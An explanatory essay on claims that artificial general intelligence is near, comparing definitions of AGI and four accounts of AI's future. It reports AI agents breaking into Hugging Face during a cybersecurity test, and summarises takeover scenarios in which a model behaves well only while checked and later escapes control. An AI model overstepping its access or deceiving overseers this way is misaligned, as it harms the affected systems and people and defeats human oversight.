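# Claims that AGI is near, and the idea of superintelligence as master or servant

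## What it means to say that AGI is near

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though researchers and companies disagree about the exact threshold. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Several heads of AI companies say that one or the other will arrive within a few years, and in 2026 some of them said that AGI was already here. Both kinds of statement are imminence claims. Investors, governments and the public act on these claims, so it matters what the claims mean and what would show them to be wrong.

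Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, traces the term AGI to Mark Gubrud, a University of Maryland graduate student who used it in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference, though hardly anyone noticed. In the early 2000s Shane Legg came up with it again, for a book that the researcher Ben Goertzel and others were preparing on machines able to handle many kinds of problem. Machine learning then could handle only one narrow task at a time, and the larger ambition was unfashionable. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Goertzel recalling that people considered anyone who talked about building thinking machines "a nutcase". In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and put the phrase on the front page of its first business plan. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, adopted AGI as its mission in 2015.

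The best-known claims that AGI is near come from people who run AI companies. They include Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI; Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models; and Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that most developers train their models on. Some people outside these companies, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, also expect superintelligence and fear it. Others, such as the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, regard AGI as a myth.

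Much of the argument that AGI is near depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, so that each advance helps produce the next. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that this loop had already started at Anthropic, where AI was writing much of the code, and that AI might be one or two years from building its successor on its own. Such a claim gets much of its force from a narrative, a story about where AI comes from, where it is going and who acts in it. The narrative gives individual facts their meaning, so the same test score can be a milestone in a story of accelerating progress or advertising in a story of an investment bubble. A frame is smaller than a narrative. It is a choice of words or comparison that makes some features of a question stand out and hides others. The phrase "AGI is coming" is a frame that makes AGI sound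 like a natural event rather than a product that companies decide to build.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gathers the results of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. These results are a lower bound on what AI could do by December 2026. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software around it preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Within days, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, internal model had generated the proof,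 and OpenAI had then used Astra to formalise and verify it. But Astra's performance was uneven, and even with tools it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Goertzel, who was using Astra in his own work, told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, but faster.

### The four components of an imminence claim

A complete claim that AGI is near includes a threshold (what a system must be able to do to count as AGI), a date, a probability, and a consequence the speaker expects. Speakers often leave out one or more of these, and listeners supply their own assumptions.

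Whether AGI is near depends largely on the threshold used to define it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open at least which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Small changes in wording can change a forecast a great deal. In expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. Full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same event, did not reach even odds until 2116, 69 years later.

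Predicted dates can be vaguer than they seem. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Fortune (2024) calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 is just under 14. Counted from the day of the post, that range runs from early 2030 to mid-2038, and Altman added that it might take longer.

Speakers mostly put the probability into words such as "could", "confident" or "a decent chance", and the choice of word affects how much it counts against them if AGI has not arrived by the date they gave. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by some date and a sceptic gives it 30%. The first forecaster then thinks it 10% likely that AGI will not arrive by that date, and the sceptic thinks it 70% likely, so if it does not arrive, the evidence favours the sceptic by seven to one. That does not strictly refute the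 first forecaster, but it counts heavily against them. It counts almost nothing against someone who said only that AGI "could" arrive by the date, because "could" is compatible with a chance of 5%.

Even if AGI arrives when predicted, its expected consequences, such as cures for diseases, may not follow on time. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a future in which most diseases are defeated and billions of people escape poverty within five to ten years of the arrival of very capable AI. It also lists reasons why intelligence alone may not be enough: cells and animals develop at their own speed, clinical trials take years, some of the necessary data does not exist yet, and laws and habits change slowly.

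### Forecasts, goals, promises and announcements

Many statements about AGI are not forecasts. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, which events can prove right or wrong, while a goal is what an organisation is trying to do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI set the goal of AGI that benefits all of humanity and said that the timeline "remains uncertain". If OpenAI never achieves that goal, the charter will not have been a false forecast.

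OpenAI's charter includes a promise that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This trigger is itself a claim that AGI is near, with a probability above 50%, a limit of two years, and the charter's own definition of AGI as the threshold. The promise is a commitment that OpenAI can keep or break, so only the judgement that triggers it can be accurate or inaccurate.

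When a company announces that it has achieved AGI, anyone can ask for the evidence the same day, but the wording of such an announcement can also be ambiguous. At the launch of Astra, Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026) observes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this is different from saying that OpenAI had tested Astra for AGI and it had passed. Brockman's phrase is a claim about how people will later divide history into eras, and those people will have to settle it. He went further in an interview, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there."

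Listeners also mistake one kind of statement for another. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Two weeks later he told fans to lower their expectations because, Fortune (2025) reported, some of them had taken employees' teasers as a sign that the company had already built it.

### Four thresholds compared

In OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than humans at "most economically valuable work". This ties AGI to jobs, so a system that wrote superb poetry but could not do accounts would fall short. The definition does not specify whether "humans" means average workers or the best in each trade, whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations, or whether physical work such as bricklaying and nursing counts. If physical work does count, software without a body may never qualify, however intelligent it is. OpenAI's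 *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work or the economy.

For some years, a good deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion, and became the preferred partner for commercialising its "pre-AGI" technologies. The deal excluded AGI itself, and Kahn notes that OpenAI's non-profit board could reportedly decide when the company had reached it. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want the declaration delayed.

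Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024. According to these documents, the two companies' 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays the same reporting but adds the condition that the systems also outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

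Profit can understate or overstate a system's intelligence. A highly intelligent system that OpenAI sold cheaply would fail the test, and on the version without the extra condition, a fairly unintelligent product with a very large number of subscribers might pass. Profit makes more sense as a contract term because accountants can measure it, though lawyers could still dispute whether a system is "able to generate" the profit before any money has come in. OpenAI was far from the required figure. Kahn gives its reported 2025 revenue as $13 billion, with $8 billion of cash burned.

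In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. On 27 April 2026 they dropped that requirement. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, which seems right. Both companies had strong reasons to define AGI precisely, but after trying a board's judgement, a profit figure and a panel of experts, they chose fixed dates instead.

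Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage, and writes instead of "powerful AI". He defines this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, from biology to writing. It can use text, audio, video, a keyboard and the internet as a person working remotely would, and it can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, though it can control robots and laboratory equipment. Its developer can run millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition requires far more skill than the charter's and is close to what others would call superintelligence. Unlike the profit test, it does not require any economic result.

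*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score to replace descriptions of AGI. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The score covers ten broad abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists have built up from more than a century of testing. Each ability is worth 10%, and the tests are adapted from those that psychologists give to people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

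Only a score of 100% counts as AGI on this scheme, so a system with nine perfect abilities and no lasting memory would score 90% and fall short, though a headline would probably describe it as 90% of the way to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they measure human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level" AI, and they do not offer the score as a predictor of automation.

These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same system is AGI. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. The claim held only under definitions that measure task performance. It did not hold under psychometric definitions, like the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, or under those that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions,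 it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may well be out of date. Newer test scores would not remove the reason for the disagreement, which is that the definitions measure different things.

### How the threshold moves

For decades, researchers redrew the line between machine and human intelligence as machines advanced, so that machines still fell short. They did this after programs won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared. Musser says the companies are now trying to erase the distinction instead.

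Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models had already reached AGI, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality as separate from level of intelligence, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models could be general even though they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, would require a system to learn and reason better than a person while reading far less. By that standard, AGI has not arrived.

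Changing the threshold for AGI is sometimes justified. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test abilities that come easily to people and that AI models lacked. Six months later Astra scored close to the maximum, at least in the set-up that preserved its reasoning, and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. That caution is reasonable, though it can look like moving the goalposts, because a test only samples an ability, and doing well on the sample is evidence of the ability rather than proof. Changing a threshold is a problem when someone declares it decisive beforehand and discovers its limits only after a machine has crossed it, or switches to an easier one in time for a product launch.

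OpenAI's own emphasis has also shifted. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published in April 2026 focus less on AGI and more on present concerns than the 2018 charter did. OpenAI's *Our principles* states the aim of giving as many people as possible "truly general AI" but does not explain how this would differ from general AI.

### Three claims taken apart

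Altman wrote in *Reflections*, a blog post of January 2025, that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026". In March 2026, Lex Fridman asked Huang on the Lex Fridman Podcast whether an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars was five, ten or twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang answered, according to the podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. "I think we've achieved AGI."

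| | Altman, January 2025 | Amodei, October 2024 | Huang, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, plus five further properties | An AI that starts, grows and runs a company worth over $1 billion |
| Date | None for AGI; 2025 for the first AI agents at work | 2026 at the earliest | Already past |
| Probability | "Confident" of the method; "may" for the agents | "Could" | "I think" |
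| Consequence | Superintelligence next, then abundance | Most diseases beaten and billions out of poverty, 5–10 years later | Modest: more software engineers at Nvidia, not fewer |

Altman's sentence claims knowledge of a method, though it reads like a forecast. It would be false if the method proved insufficient, for instance if OpenAI carried out its plan with ample computing power and still got stuck, or if AGI eventually came from an idea that nobody at the company had in January 2025. Because the sentence gives no date, OpenAI can always reply that it has not finished. In the next sentence of his post, Altman writes that in 2025 the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. This claim is easier to prove wrong because it gives a year and a measurable effect, and its only hedge is the word "may".

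Of the three, Amodei's threshold is the most carefully described and his date is the hardest to prove wrong. If 2026 ends without powerful AI, his prediction will not have failed, because he also said it could take much longer. AI may already be close to meeting part of his definition. His first example of what such a model could do was to prove unsolved theorems, and OpenAI's internal model has produced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. But the definition requires a model to have every listed property at once and across most fields, so one proof, however impressive, would not meet it.

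Amodei's essay of January 2026 is easier to test. He sees "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few. If "very strong" means 90% and "few" means five, the absence of powerful AI in January 2031 would count heavily against the forecast. The essay also claims that if AI keeps improving exponentially, it can only be a few years before it is better than humans at essentially everything. Five more years of steady exponential gains would refute this claim if people were still clearly ahead at important kinds of work.

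Huang's claim is the easiest to check, mainly because Fridman supplied the threshold of an AI building a billion-dollar company. Huang named no AI that had done so. Pressed on whether an AI could run such a company, he said it was "possible", and pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. His example was an app that a few billion people use for 50 cents each before it goes out of business. Two billion users at 50 cents each would bring in a billion dollars in revenue, which is not the same as the company being worth a billion. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

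Within about two minutes, Huang had gone from "we've achieved AGI" to suggesting that an AI might get lucky with an app. That weaker claim may well be right, but there was no evidence for the stronger one, that AI has already met Fridman's test. In September 2026, after the release of Astra, Huang said again that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither he nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, which makes the later statement harder to check than the one on the podcast.

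### Whether the term is too vague to use

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI "a vague signifier" and argue that its definitions mostly serve the financial interests of whoever offers them. Kahn recounts that even Altman told Bloomberg News that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", around the time he said he was confident he knew how to build it. The argument goes that if the people building AGI cannot say what it is, the public learns nothing from being told that it is near.

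Aguilera Briones borrows the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept. Words like "art" and "democracy" both describe and praise, so competent speakers keep disagreeing about them whatever the facts are. "Intelligence" seems at least partly like this. If it is, no number of benchmark results will settle what AGI is.

A claim about AGI can be made precise by specifying a threshold, just as "taller than 1.90 metres" is more precise than "tall". A forecast that gives a 70% chance that a single system will score 100% on the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues by the end of 2028 is easier to check than one that says AGI will probably arrive by then. People who otherwise disagree can agree on such a threshold. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies' claims, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, together drew up ten very different tasks. According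 to the AGI Society, their rule was that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

Setting a threshold for AGI answers the charge of vagueness only if the speaker keeps to it. A score of 100% would not show that AI was about to replace most workers, and profits of $100 billion would not show that any system had outthought a Nobel Prize winner. A speaker who uses an easy test to establish that AGI has arrived, and then claims the consequences of passing a harder one, has switched definitions. Setting a threshold also doesn't settle who should choose it. Aguilera Briones compares a company's own definition of AGI to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard may be sound, but there is good reason to want a second one from somebody else.

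## Four competing accounts of where AI is heading

People who agree on a threshold for AGI can still disagree about whether a machine will ever pass it and what will happen if one does. Four accounts of where AI is heading recurred in the public debate of 2025 and 2026. Leading developers expect AGI within a few years and, provided the right people build it, an age of abundance. Another group expects superintelligence soon but thinks it will probably escape human control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and expect its effects to spread over decades, as those of electricity did. Critics such as Hanna and Bender regard AGI as a myth that serves the people selling it. For short, these are the abundance, takeover, normal-technology and myth accounts.

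### Abundance, if the right people build it

The case for abundance starts with AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that he now believed AI would do this research from end to end. He called it a reluctant view and was not sure society was ready. If he is right, a shortage of researchers will no longer hold progress back, because developers can run more copies of the AI. The same systems could then work on disease, energy and materials, which is roughly the path from powerful AI to cures that Amodei describes in his 2024 essay.

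Abundance also has to reach people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Hanna and Bender quote, expects AI to "crash wages" while the cost of producing one more unit of most consumer goods falls towards zero. People who live on wages are better off only if prices fall faster than their pay, or if they have another source of income. Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of access to AGI, a "universal basic compute" modelled on universal basic income.

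The condition about the right people goes back to OpenAI's launch in 2015, when its founders wrote that human-level AI could benefit society enormously and could do equally great damage "if built or used incorrectly". The strongest version of the argument assumes that somebody will build AGI whatever any single company does. A company that abstains then changes only who gets there first, while a careful company that stays in the race may improve the outcome, even if it speeds the race up a little. For this to work, the assumption must be true and the company must be able to stay ahead while being careful. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to the assumption, arguing that "if we don't, someone else will" makes AGI look inevitable and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already exists.

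Weston and Foerster (2025), writing from Meta in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, would rather build AI that does research with people than AI that improves itself. They describe self-improving AI as "fraught with danger" and say it may take time to achieve. They expect the collaborative approach to be quicker to achieve and safer.

### Superintelligence that escapes control

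The best-known version of the takeover account is a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month as it uses its AI to speed up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland tops the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting project. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it more fun to read.

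In the scenario's early 2026, a model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster, so the company improves its training methods as much in one week as it would have in a week and a half without AI. The scenario attributes about half of all AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. It is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but in "research taste", the ability to judge what is worth studying, it only matches a scientist at the company's 25th percentile. Over the rest of 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks.

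Kokotajlo and colleagues do not think such a speed-up can last. They imagine an AI that makes research 100 times faster in a field where ordinary scientists would reach diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years. The AI would reach those limits in 18 to 37 days. That answers the objection that nothing grows exponentially forever, but it isn't very reassuring, since people would have about a month to notice and correct anything that went wrong.

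OpenBrain trains its models to follow a written specification, but nobody can check whether the training has worked. A model that has been honest in every test may be firmly committed to honesty, or it may have learned only that honesty earns good ratings when somebody can verify the answer. To find out which, researchers would need to read the network's internals, which they cannot yet do in the story. Then Chinese spies steal Agent-2, giving the company and the US government another reason to hurry. The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on and its AIs eventually kill off humanity. In the other, it slows down and a small group of people keeps control.

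*AI 2027* uses a story to show how one event could lead to another. In it, a better coding model is a step towards an intelligence explosion, and a stolen file is a reason to skip safety tests. But each added detail makes a story more vivid and less likely to come true as told. Ten steps that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, have only about an 11% chance of all happening. Its authors seem well aware of this. They hope the story will "rhyme with reality", warn that everything after 2026 is much less well grounded than what comes before, and say that the leap to superhuman AI could go about five times slower or faster than they describe.

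Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a bleaker account that depends less on dates. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them, so the systems end up with aims that nobody chose. A superintelligence pursuing such aims would take the resources people live on and have no need to keep people alive. Developers could not learn from the failure, because nobody would survive it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, whereas in one ending of *AI 2027* a company averts catastrophe by slowing down in time.

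### AI as normal technology

Two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their category of "normal" technologies includes ones as important as electricity and the internet. They mean that AI changes society through a chain of steps, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and organisations adopt the products, and eventually the adopters reorganise their work around them. A better model directly speeds up only the start of this chain.

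Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the benefits barely appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Self-driving cars are a more recent case. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Cars learned to drive through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people.

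The number of people who have tried AI is a poor measure of how much they use it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that nearly a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. They add that GPT-5, which switches to such a model automatically, raised use dramatically. This increase counts somewhat against their position, because one product change removed an obstacle that had lasted nearly a year, so not every barrier to diffusion takes decades to overcome.

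On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But people have always gained power from their tools, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. Those who expect a takeover doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from acquiring power, so they concentrate on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on limiting its power.

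This view led them to predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that these tasks, unlike chess, involve a lot of unavoidable error, and that skilled humans are already close to the limit. Alexander replied that there is no reason evolution on the savannah would have brought humans to the best possible forecasting score. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from tools and training rather than biology, and that advances in AI may improve human performance too. That is a fair point about people, but it makes the predictions harder to test, because a win by a human team using the latest AI would be weak evidence that AI can't outperform people.

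The two sides disagree most directly about diffusion. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, first disputes the claim that advanced AI will diffuse slowly. Recursive self-improvement matters much more to Alexander than to Narayanan and Kapoor. They wrote in the guide that the AI community was "nowhere close" to it, and that it would not produce superintelligence even if it happened, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the systems. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement happens.

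Slow diffusion offers no protection from criminals or terrorists, who can use a new model without first reorganising a company. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economics but not their views on safety. They propose countering misuse through resilience, which means strengthening the things people might attack, for example by paying experts to find software flaws, screening orders for synthetic biology, and helping hospitals and power grids defend themselves. They consider restrictions on who can have advanced AI brittle, because these depend on a single chokepoint and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. They also admit that the US federal government is not known for competence at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.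 Someone can therefore expect slow economic change and still be very worried about the next few years.

Critics from opposite sides object to the word "normal". A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* understands Narayanan to expect a gradual path, over a few decades, to systems that can replace people in much of what they do, and considers "normal" the wrong word for that. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The education writer Audrey Watters rejects the label for other reasons. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), she notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book was called *AI Snake Oil* and treats the new term as a marked change of rhetoric. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the title, but that it would not have conveyed what they were arguing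 against.

### AGI as a myth

Hanna and Bender object to the effects of believing in AGI as well as to the vagueness of the term. They argue that this belief persuades officials that a program good at predicting words can also fill gaps in social services. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has suggested AI as an answer to traffic and homelessness. They also argue that the belief excuses people from their obligations to one another. If superintelligence will soon provide for everyone, then wages, public science and welfare can look temporary and hardly worth defending. Hanna and Bender call this "a cover for abandoning the current social contract".

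The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who has dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change and that AGI has a better chance. The argument can justify almost any expense or harm, because the promised benefit has no upper limit and nobody has to explain how it will come about. Earlier promoters of technical fixes at least had to show how the fix would work. AI Now cites as a precedent the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear of Japan, and which failed to meet its own goals.

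In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, and proposed using that name instead of artificial intelligence. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, sees the speech as one sign of a discussion trapped in "broken metaphors", split between panic about rogue minds and utopian hype. AI Now's researchers also treat hopes and fears of AGI as "twin myths", because both portray the technology as immensely powerful and worth investing in.

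The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to another word, "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she recalls a conversation with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who warns of losing control to "superhuman" AI. She asked him how a system without empathy or conscious self-reflection could be superhuman merely because it solved problems faster. Bengio asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. Vallor concluded that they disagreed about human beings but hardly at all about machine learning. She thinks "superhuman" should mean human but more so, like Superman, who loves and grieves as well as flies. Outperforming people isn't enough, since nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for running faster than they do. She also argues that researchers once measured AGI against the whole human mind, and that OpenAI replaced this standard with economically valuable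 work, which leaves everything without a market price out of the definition of intelligence.

Vallor's argument holds even if AI becomes extremely capable, because it concerns what people should value in themselves. It does not show, and she does not claim, that capable AI would be harmless. She agrees with Bengio that unpredictable systems in defence and infrastructure urgently need governing, but she disputes that anyone has to call them superhuman to make that case.

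### Where the accounts agree and differ

| | Abundance | Takeover | Normal technology | Myth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | AGI, then superintelligence, cures and cheap goods | Superintelligence that nobody can control | Far more capable AI that people still control | No AGI; more money and power for AI companies |
| Speed | A few years | A few years, give or take a lot | Decades | An arrival that is always just ahead |
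| Who acts | A handful of developers | Developers and governments, then the AIs | Firms, workers, institutions and voters | Executives, investors and politicians |
| Who gets the blame | Careless or hostile rivals | Developers who race | Institutions that fail to adapt | Those who sell AGI and officials who believe them |
| Remedy | Let careful developers get there first | Slow down or stop; learn to align AI | Resilience and better ordinary policymaking | Reject the premise; deal with present problems |

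The abundance and takeover accounts both assume that AI will soon do its own research and shortly afterwards surpass people at almost everything. Their supporters can look at the same chart and make the same forecast for next year's models. They disagree about whether anyone will be able to direct the AI that results, and therefore about whether a careful company helps by building it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the inference that capable AI will rapidly change the world, while Hanna and Bender reject the way its capability is described. This difference is easy to miss because both pairs dislike the word "superintelligence", but it determines how they should react to a breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one should change anybody's view of their thesis. But an impressive model could count against a critic's claim that language models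 only recombine existing text.

### Speed, scale and direction

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), helps sort these disagreements by breaking the shared premise into three claims. The first, imminent self-improvement, is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and progress will speed up dramatically. The second, imminent superintelligence, is that superintelligence will quickly follow from this. The third, imminent transformation, is that perhaps a century of technological progress will happen in a decade. Each claim includes a view about the direction of AI and another about speed and scale.

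Williams favours what he calls responsible AI scepticism. Responsible sceptics admit that AI is improving rapidly, do not dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, and do not assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. They still doubt the three claims, partly because predictions of the largest and fastest change in history should start from low odds. Williams counts Narayanan among these sceptics and is broadly sympathetic to them, but he thinks that none of their arguments is decisive. In his view, the best ones show at most that change will be slower, patchier or smaller than the enthusiasts expect, not that it will take a different direction.

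He has strong evidence about the direction of AI progress. The length of software task that the best systems complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Task length here is the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

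Some sceptics do dispute the direction. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. Newport also calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical detail. Williams could reply that this is not among the strongest arguments, but he needs an independent reason for saying so, or else "the best sceptics accept the direction" becomes true by definition. He has one for self-improvement, since AI already appears to be speeding up AI development, but much less of one for superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, so they can hardly agree that AI is heading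 towards it.

Of the three claims, the one about self-improvement could also be right while the one about superintelligence is wrong. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence across every domain. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the warning that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An automated researcher might improve very quickly at whatever its tests can score and much less at everything else.

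Suppose, though, that Williams is right and only the timetable is in dispute. He thinks this should weigh heavily on collective decisions, since the enthusiasts might be right about speed as well. Narayanan and Kapoor instead compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when preparing for an industrial world made sense but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. Their analogy is persuasive for problems that people will see coming, but weaker for an irreversible loss of control, because preparing afterwards would be no use.

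### An awkward fact for each account

The Hugging Face break-in casts doubt on the idea that AGI will turn out fine if the right people build it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. Sinha names the incident as one of two triggers for the alarm about AI safety that September. The other was the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI might wipe out humanity before the decade was over. The same month, Newport reports, several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic both present themselves as careful builders. Defenders of the abundance account can answer that the break-in happened during a test, that the companies are learning from it, and that less careful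 builders would do worse.

Good behaviour by more capable agents would be evidence for the abundance account over the takeover account, especially if the agents had no sign that anyone was watching. It would not be conclusive, because Kokotajlo and colleagues expect a misaligned model to behave well while people can check on it. Tools that read a model's aims from its internals would give better evidence, provided researchers had first shown that the tools could catch models deliberately trained to hide something.

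The takeover account depends on AI agents being able to do real research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) describes two "shadow evaluations", in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors graded the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a small sample, and one side of the dispute ran the test, since Narayanan and Kapoor list this research among their own team's work in *At a glance*. The result also doesn't clearly count against *AI 2027*, because in that scenario engineering skill comes first and research taste arrives only in January 2027. But if agents still fail such tests after two or three more generations of models, the scenario's whole timetable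 will have to be lengthened. The abundance account would also be weaker, since it relies on the same automated researchers.

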